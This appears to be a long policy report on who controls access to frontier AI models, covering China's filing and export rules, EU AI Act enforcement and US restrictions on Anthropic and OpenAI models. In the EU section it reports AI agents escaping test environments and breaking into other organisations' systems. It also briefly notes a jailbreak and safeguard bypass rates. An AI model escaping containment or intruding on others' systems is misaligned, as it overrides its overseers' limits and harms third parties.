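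By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services in China had completed national filing and local authorities had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The national register grew by 497 services between January and October 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. These figures count services, not models or companies. They also exclude unsuccessful filings and registrations, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate.

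In Beijing, officials give applicants individual guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). With this guidance, an applicant can fix a problem before it leads to a refusal, but outsiders cannot see what officials asked the company to change.

The CAC can take down a public service that has not filed, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

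A foreign developer that wanted to serve the Chinese public would have to pass the same assessment, including its political questions. The Measures let the CAC arrange to block foreign services that break the rules. TC260-003 also required providers who build on another company's model to use one that had completed filing, which ruled out a public Chinese chatbot running on an unfiled American model. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China under their own terms, so users there would remain cut off if only the Chinese government or only the companies changed their rules.

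### Exact pass marks and vague content rules

The Measures require providers to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of 12 ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. TC260-003 divided violations of these values into eight kinds, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the country's image.

A 95% refusal rate is less precise than it looks because somebody first has to decide which questions a model should refuse. If a user asks why a province has run up large debts, one official might see a request for economic information, and another might see an invitation to damage the country's image. They can then reach opposite results using the same pass mark. A provider that cannot predict which official it will get has a reason to block the question, since an unnecessary refusal will usually do it less harm than a political offence.

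Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes official guidance from September 2025 that requires providers in China to immediately report certain serious incidents, such as grave violations of socialist core values. The duty applies if an incident happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or "may cause adverse social effects". Providers have to guess how officials will judge the last condition. Mondaq found that penalties across China were mostly for content and missing filings.

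On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police published the results of its inspections of AI services that had filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. More than 200 services had not met a separate legal requirement for cybersecurity grading. The bureau wrote that most operators concentrated on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over output and data. It warned that filing is a condition of entry and does not prove that a service is safe.

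The bureau enforces the cybersecurity rules that it found companies neglecting, so it has an interest in stressing those rules. Its findings still fit companies' incentives, since a company that knows officials will check its chatbot's political answers before launch will put money into those answers first. Unlike the unpublished US framework, the system gives the public a list of the services that have passed.

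### The draft export controls of October 2026

Besides the filing system, which governs what people in China can use, China has an export-control list that restricts what Chinese companies can send abroad. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export six of the AI technologies and would need a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. Comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the additions as a proposal.

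Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the entries in English. The proposed bans cover tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to avoid detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The bans also cover high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on "core data", a legal category of highly sensitive national data. Technologies that would need a licence include AI tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs and methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

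For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first figure matches the threshold in the abandoned US Diffusion Rule. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached that threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computation. Four Chinese models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

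The third test gives officials the most discretion. The draft refers to "mainstream" testing organisations without naming any, and counts rankings for overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". Rankings often differ, so a model might be ninth on one list and fifteenth on another. Its position can also fall when a competitor releases a better model, so a developer could need a licence one month and not the next without changing its own model.

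The legal treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches the foreign customer. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's explanation that the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside the controls on large models |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls on large models |
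| Provider's own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights given to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, with almost immediate clearance |
| Technology already public | Exempt |

In June, the US Commerce Department had treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as requiring an export licence. China's ministry did not, so the firm in Tirana could use a restricted Chinese model through an API without anyone applying for a licence. The Chinese developer would have to apply if the firm wanted unpublished weights for its own server because a hospital insisted on keeping its data in the building.

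The exemption for public technology protects people who already use Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the list becomes final. Future releases are less certain, and Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses relying on DeepSeek or Alibaba may be unsure about new versions. Automatic licensing would limit the disruption, but officials could later narrow its scope.

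The ministry says the controls are meant to stop hostile groups from misusing AI and to keep the technology under human control. The ban on tools for writing malicious code fits that aim well, but the rules on large models fit it less well because a foreign attacker who couldn't copy a restricted model could still use it through an API. ChinaTalk therefore classes the entries on large models and chip design as mainly protecting intellectual property. China has also used the list in trade disputes. It added algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

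### Registration before the list is final

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and lasts until the final list is in force. Companies must register with the commerce ministry to export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. Each company must decide for itself whether its technology is covered. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases.

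The rule on foreign control concerns situations like that of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that similar deals would now need an export licence, and that moving abroad would not take a company out of Chinese jurisdiction. ChinaTalk also found no earlier case in which the ministry had required registration based on a draft.

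Registration seems to have been quick for at least two companies. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The account added that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). State media had an obvious interest in calming the industry. The two companies had also registered under the temporary rule rather than obtained licences, so their experience is weak evidence of how officials will treat licence applications.

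### The EU's powers after release

The EU's AI Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documents, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese draft's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, but can release the model without waiting for an answer. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

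These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, which it does through its specialist department, the AI Office. The office can start by sending the provider a written request for information, which must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. It may talk to the provider before sending the request.

If a provider's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies with the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may have to give the evaluators access to the model through an API or hand over source code.

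Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A demand to restrict a model only has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can avoid a demand by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider refuses a demand, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

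The Commission must give the provider reasons for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider. The provider can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a restriction, so a provider that wants to keep selling during the case must ask the court for an interim order.

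### The first use of the Commission's powers

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed using only the first of these powers. It sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

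Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument fits Article 55 better, because a provider's duty to assess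 risk can cover a model's development as well as its sale.

Either way, the case is a poor test of the power to restrict access. Removing a product from the market would not stop a developer from running an unreleased model in its own laboratory. The Commission also faces political pressure, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Who decides, and who can object

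| | China's filing system | China's draft export controls | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CAC and local authorities | Commerce ministry | European Commission |
| Criteria | Numerical pass marks and broad content rules | Technical thresholds and an open-ended top-10 test | Duties in the Act; measures must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Notice and reasons | Requirements known before launch; the Measures give no specific right to reasons | Draft open to comment, but registration immediate | Reasons and a hearing, usually beforehand |
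| Appeal | General administrative law | Administrative review or the courts | EU courts |

All three are more formal than the US arrangement for reviewing models before release, because a developer can read the rules and knows which authority applies them. They differ more in how a developer can challenge a bad decision. A Chinese provider that challenged a finding on socialist core values would need a court under Communist Party leadership to overrule the state on a political question. In the EU, judges independent of the Commission can decide whether a restriction was necessary, though no provider has yet brought such a challenge.

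In all of these procedures, the developer files, registers or answers the Commission, and the model's users have no comparable role. A European company that lost access to a model because of a Commission decision could generally challenge the decision in the EU's courts only if it showed that the decision concerned it directly and individually. That would be very hard for a business that is one customer among thousands.

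## Who is left out and on what grounds

Users have no role in these procedures, but some are much more likely than others to lose access. Gatekeepers have excluded people because of their nationality, country, employer's size or lack of contacts, sometimes for good reasons.

### Four forms of unequal treatment

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The rule names a trait, such as nationality | The June 2026 order barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models unless the company had a licence |
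| Indirect | A neutral rule falls harder on some groups | Anthropic favoured partners whose failure could affect 100 million people, which few organisations in a small country can match |
| Statistical | The gatekeeper treats membership of a group as evidence about each member | Anthropic excludes all companies under Chinese control because some might have to help Chinese intelligence |
| Relational | Access follows contacts or favour | A large customer can ask its account manager for a restricted model, while a small firm may not know whom to ask |

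A single rule can take several of these forms. Anthropic's ownership rule is direct because it explicitly applies to companies controlled from an unsupported country. It is also statistical because it uses that trait as a proxy for the risk that a particular company will hand over data.

Unequal treatment can be justified, as when a developer refuses a hacking tool to someone convicted of computer extortion. The refusal is based on that person's own conduct, which is relevant to the risk. Unequal treatment becomes unjustified discrimination when the reason for it has little to do with risk or benefit, or when a fairer method would work about as well. Officials who fear an attack may need a crude rule for a few days, but that excuse weakens once they have had time to write a better rule.

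Statistical exclusion is the hardest form to judge because the generalisation behind it may be accurate. Malicious users may be more common in one country than another, yet nearly all users in both may be honest. Even a fairly accurate identity check can reject many more honest people than malicious ones, and a ban on a whole nationality doesn't check individuals at all.

### Foreign staff and residents of the United States

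The June order depended on the legal meaning of "foreign person". The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* applies the term to anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a member of certain protected groups, mainly refugees and people with asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, even after years in the US.

Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign nationals", which in everyday English includes green-card holders. A rumour spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined the company a month earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, Karpathy was exempt because he had a green card, but the order did apply to colleagues without permanent residence.

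The term "foreign person" covers organisations that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, as well as foreign governments and their agencies. As worded, the order therefore covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order's scope differed from that of Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic refuses to serve a Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware, even though the subsidiary is not itself a foreign person. Its terms allow a hospital in Canada, which is a foreign person, to be a customer.

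The order also affected foreigners who worked for Anthropic's American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find out which foreign employees and contractors could use either model, including through automated systems that send requests without anyone choosing a model. Few companies would have had a reason to keep track of that access before the order.

The letter of 26 June let foreign staff at Anthropic and the approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Mayer Brown explains. An equally qualified foreigner at an unapproved company still could not. The government had approved employers without assessing the foreigners who worked for them.

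Citing The Information, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that officials discussed barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but left the ban out of the June executive order after the industry objected. The article also cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied overseas, so a ban on foreign persons would affect a smaller share. It would still stop many people from building models and testing their safety.

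### Employment discrimination and export rules

An American employer can get into legal trouble for giving a foreign employee controlled technology without a licence, or for rejecting foreigners too quickly. The anti-discrimination statute, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), covers hiring, recruitment and firing. It forbids discrimination based on national origin against anyone with permission to work, though a separate civil rights law handles many of those cases. It forbids discrimination based on citizenship status only against "protected individuals".

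| Worker | Foreign person under export law? | Protected from citizenship bias? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| Green-card holder | No | Usually |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Worker on a temporary visa | Yes | No |

The two laws fit together fairly well, because the workers who may need an export licence are mostly those without protection from citizenship bias. Some green-card holders are an exception. They lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, but export law still doesn't treat them as foreign. An employer that rejected such a person could not justify the decision by citing export rules, but the person could not bring a claim of citizenship bias under the law against such bias.

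The statute lets an employer discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Export rules do not require it, although employers sometimes assume they do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that these rules restrict access to technology and contain no hiring requirements. A laboratory therefore should not advertise a job as open only to U.S. citizens just because the job involves controlled technology. The department's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors* likewise says that employers' duties "do not change" when they comply with export law.

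Employers that open jobs to green-card holders and refugees as well as citizens may still be discriminating unlawfully. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* warns that a policy of not hiring "foreign persons", a term that doesn't cover these three groups, could be unlawful if, for example, an employer uses it to avoid applicants from a particular country.

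The immigration statute does not mention employees who keep their jobs but lose access to a tool they need, as Anthropic's foreign staff did under the June order. It doesn't protect customers either, so a French student in Boston who lost access to Fable 5 on a personal account would have had no claim under it, whatever the reason for the ban.

The Justice Department advises employers to ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status only from workers whose jobs involve controlled items, and to keep this separate from the check on their right to work. This advice suits a factory with a few controlled machines, but if the controlled item is a chatbot that every department uses, the employer has a reason to ask every worker.

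Just Security proposes judging individuals by their conduct and contacts, as some arms-export rules already allow. Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and government lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face a closer review, and the few who could copy the weights or turn off safeguards would face the strictest checks. A week before the June order, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies government help with vetting their staff.

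This would be fairer than a ban on all foreigners, but it could still discriminate indirectly. The arms rules treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals as grounds for concern. A researcher who visits parents in China every year could raise the same warning as one who meets Chinese officials. Reviewers would need to ask about the purpose of the contact, and anyone who failed the review would need a way to explain that contact. California law lets employees request copies of some background reports, but a witness told the Senate that having to provide them can stop companies from making counterintelligence checks at all.

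### Allied countries and their banks

All 11 launch partners that Anthropic named for Mythos Preview in April were American. On 21 April, CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that several large US banks had access to the model and that European and British banks might get it within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access so that none would be at a disadvantage.

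On 29 May, British banks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to let them try it but that access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". According to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, Bailey could not explain why the process differed between companies. President Trump had not yet signed the executive order on early access, so if Bailey was right, U.S. officials were already influencing who got the model without a published procedure.

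US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent probably told Japan's three largest banks at a meeting in Japan on 12 May that they would get access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to a Nikkei report cited in CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month*. On 2 June Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the government and several financial institutions were among the new users. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* adds that the Japanese government had been asking for the model and was "very grateful".

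If the Nikkei report is correct, a member of the US cabinet told foreign banks that they could have a private company's product. That suggests access depended partly on contact between governments. Japan's banks may have met Anthropic's security requirements before British banks did, so the report does not show that Japan received a favour.

A European Commission spokesman said in May that the Commission had also been asking for access to Mythos for weeks without success. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that OpenAI was meanwhile sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments and businesses. Competition between developers can therefore help an institution that one of them keeps waiting, unless the US government restricts both.

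Anthropic's expansion on 2 June included many more allies. In the Financial Times's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, a person familiar with the plan named 14 countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* gives the same list with the United Kingdom added. Of these 15 countries, only India is not high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list may be incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to expand its geographical reach much further.

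Ten days later the export-control order interrupted the expansion. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited but denied entry. Cisco and Dragos are American, but they had also joined earlier, so nationality may not fully explain the difference.

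Bailey argued for sharing the model with allies because banks in different countries depend so heavily on one another that protecting only domestic banks does not solve the problem. An attack that began at an unprotected bank in London could quickly reach New York. Excluding foreign banks can therefore leave American banks less safe, unless giving foreign banks access creates a larger risk that the model leaks.

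### Views from outside the United States and Europe

In July, officials from several countries' AI safety institutes met in Seoul. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information before imposing similar restrictions again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, was concerned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. He was concerned even though South Korean companies had been among the first foreign companies to get access to Mythos.

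In India, the worry was about jobs and exports. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reported concern for the country's large IT services industry, which uses American AI tools in its work. An Indian company that writes software for a foreign bank could miss a deadline because of an order to a supplier in California.

The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, raised the problem in April, before the US government had restricted any model. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), it discussed OpenAI's decision to offer its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to trusted users, and asked who decides which users are legitimate, particularly when researchers work outside Western institutions. Suppose a biologist in Lahore and one in Boston plan the same experiment with the same precautions. A reviewer in San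 Francisco may recognise only the Boston laboratory and reject the Lahore biologist without applying any rule about Pakistan.

Governments that fear losing access can support local models or use open-weight ones. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists local projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. It also notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. American restrictions could thus increase Chinese influence in the countries they exclude. RUSI doubts that local projects can make a country fully independent, because the country would still need chips, data centres and skilled staff.

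Wealthier countries had begun to reduce their dependence on American technology before the June shutdown. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) mentions that the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft. Switching search engines is much easier than building a frontier model, so these examples are better evidence of governments' motives than of their chances of success.

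Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access. If Washington then cut off an ally, the companies would risk losing the use of expensive data centres, so they would have a reason to object. A poor country with an unreliable electricity supply has much less to offer, so such deals could widen the gap between US allies and everyone else.

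### Small organisations

Executive Order 14409 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with cybersecurity tools. That help includes covered frontier models only "where appropriate", so the order does not guarantee any of these organisations access to a model.

No rural hospital, community bank or local utility is among the publicly named early partners of Anthropic or OpenAI. The only bank on Anthropic's April list was JPMorganChase, the largest in the United States, though CNA's source said Bank of America had also taken part from the start. OpenAI's named partners for Daybreak were technology and security companies. Anthropic's June expansion included power, water and healthcare organisations, but the company did not name them, so some could be small.

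The US government's late-June list seems to have followed Anthropic's earlier choices. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a Reuters report reprinted by Hiru News, quotes a source who said that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and that many of the organizations on it already belonged to Project Glasswing. A company that Anthropic overlooked in April could therefore have been left out again in June, even if nobody had judged it a risk.

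Leaving small organisations out can be sensible. A rural hospital buys most of its software and usually has no source code to scan, while a supplier that fixes a flaw can protect thousands of hospitals. But the supplier cannot see a hospital's own mistakes, such as a former employee's account that still works, or make an understaffed hospital install the fix. The hospital needs its own staff or an outside security firm for these problems, so access rules that exclude small security firms also affect the hospitals that hire them.

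Price can exclude organisations that pass every check. After the trial period, Anthropic's rate for Mythos Preview is $25,000 per billion input tokens, with output charged separately. A large bank could easily afford this, but a local water company might have to choose between the model and part of an employee's salary. Leicht expects this problem to continue because the best models need scarce computing power, which developers can sell to whoever pays most. Older abilities get cheaper over time, but attackers may have newer ones by the time these organisations can afford them.

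### Independent researchers

Independent researchers often look for faults that a developer would prefer not to publicise, and they usually need the developer's permission to do it. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for the lower of its two security tiers, and Anthropic limits them to the lowest of three. A skilled freelancer therefore cannot apply for some tools that an average testing company can. The companies can defend this rule because organisations are easier to identify, monitor and hold responsible, but how researchers are employed is weak evidence of their honesty.

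Some researchers have also complained on OpenAI's forum that they lost access or couldn't get it. Their posts suggest that the checks were unreliable, not that OpenAI was punishing them for unwelcome findings.

According to RUSI, some security researchers did not understand which kind of access a developer had given them or how much freedom they had to test the model. If a test finds no dangerous behaviour, researchers who do not know which version of the model they are testing cannot tell whether the model is safe or a filter blocked the request.

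Professional evaluators have a similar problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" but does not define the term, and RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Evaluators may also hold back criticism to keep being invited, which the neutral board proposed in 2021 was meant to prevent.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that developers' terms and enforcement made some researchers afraid that good-faith safety tests would lead to a lawsuit or a suspended account. They proposed that developers commit to protecting such research from both. This would help researchers who can already use a model, but it would not have helped researchers outside the programme test Mythos Preview in April, because they had no access to it.

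### Rewards for allies and penalties for critics

When the US government approved about 100 organisations for Mythos 5, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." Secret criteria make political favouritism possible, but the secrecy does not prove that any occurred.

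The most worrying examples are hypothetical. Conner imagines an administration that gives a model to one party's national committee before an election and withholds it from the other. Leicht predicts that the United States may use access to frontier models as leverage in trade or foreign policy, since the Trump administration already combines unrelated disputes in its negotiations. A government could, for example, offer a foreign country's banks a security model in return for lower tariffs.

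The best-documented case of political punishment involves a developer, Anthropic. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation gives some basis to the fear of such punishment, although the appeals court in Washington attributed a related measure to a contract dispute. Contractors that had not criticised anyone also lost the use of Claude for military work.

Senior officials' opinions of a company can also change quickly. RUSI reports that after a G7 meeting in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, although the export controls were still in force. Other departments had not reviewed the June order, according to Kessler's testimony in S&P Global. Such a review would give more officials a chance to object to a decision based on a personal or political dispute, though it would not rule out favouritism.

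No public evidence shows that officials have refused a particular customer early access because of its politics. Outsiders could hardly detect such a refusal, because the government has withheld the names of the partners it cleared and has not said whether it rejected any. An investigator looking for bias would need to compare the organisations that officials approved with similar ones they rejected. Even that comparison would miss companies that avoided criticising the administration to protect their chances. A bank that hopes for early access has a reason to do this, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

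## Whether restricting access reduces harm

Shutting out foreign banks, rural hospitals and freelance researchers could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm. That is hard to establish because nobody can count the attacks a restriction prevented. Governments and companies also restrict models for several reasons, and evidence that supports one reason may be irrelevant to another.

### Four reasons to restrict a model

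| Reason | How it should work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Attackers cannot get the model | Attackers who fail the check do less damage and find no substitute |
| Giving defenders a head start | Defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them | Users install repairs before attackers get a comparable model |
| Stopping copying | Rivals get fewer answers to train on | Rivals fall further behind after losing access |
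| Preserving national advantage | Rival states stay behind | The gap between countries widens, and the wider gap makes people safer |

One restriction can serve several of these aims. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access, it also wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

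The aims can also conflict. Leicht points out that the National Security Agency may keep some software flaws secret for its own operations. If so, it would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could use them before others fixed them. Delaying wider access for that purpose would serve national advantage but leave hospitals exposed for longer. Leicht presents this as a possible motive and has no evidence that the agency has acted on it.

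Evidence on whether restrictions limit copying is indirect. Leicht cites reports that developers such as DeepSeek, six to nine months behind the frontier, owed part of their success to distillation. If so, they should fall further behind when American companies close their accounts. But in computer security the gap has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This is only weak evidence against the restrictions, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

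### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose attackers cause $100 million of damage a month with existing tools and would cause $130 million if a new model went on general sale. The new model's marginal risk is $30 million a month, which is the most that restricting access to it could prevent. If another company then publishes a model that raises the damage to $125 million even without the new model, the restriction can prevent only $5 million a month.

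Critics of the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used this reasoning when they pointed out that other models could do what the reported jailbreak made Fable 5 do. Uren (2026) applied it more widely in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agreed with what he took to be the view of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States and four close allies) that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

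That argument became stronger in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that, like Mythos Preview, the model was good at building complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor's model, but AISI also met little resistance from the two open-weight models it tested.

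A model's marginal risk depends on its price as well as its ability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker may not need the best model if they can run DeepSeek's about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6.

If each model is judged only by its marginal risk, every developer can justify a release by pointing to the others' models. If ten companies in turn release models that each raise the damage by 3%, the total damage rises by about a third, even though no single release adds much. A gatekeeper therefore has some reason to consider the likely cumulative effect of a series of releases as well as the effect of the next one.

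### How long a restriction can protect people

A restriction protects people only while it keeps attackers from an ability they cannot get elsewhere. In a simple model of this, the protected period begins when selected defenders receive access. It ends when the gate opens to everyone or when a comparable ungated model appears, whichever comes first:

protected period = the shorter of (time until the gate opens) and (time until a comparable ungated model appears)

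The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the time until a comparable model appears. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at computer security, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Case | Gate opens after | Comparable model after | Protected period |
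|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | About 180–210 days | 13 days |
| Invented 90-day gate | 90 days | About 180–210 days | 90 days |
| Invented one-year gate | 365 days | About 180–210 days | About 180–210 days |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public long before an open-weight model was likely to match it, so the protected period lasted only as long as the 13-day preview. That left very little time for repairs. Serious flaws in open-source software take an average of two weeks to patch, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, so a flaw that a partner found on the first day might still have been unpatched at the public launch. The delay was probably more useful for testing, because the government's evaluators examined the model during the preview.

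A hypothetical one-year restriction on a frontier model would still exclude honest users after about seven months, when attackers could use a comparable open-weight model instead. If open-weight models caught up in only four months, the shortest lag in AISI's range, the restriction would give no protection for the last eight months.

The lag also depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short security tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a four-month lag in general ability as of May. AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

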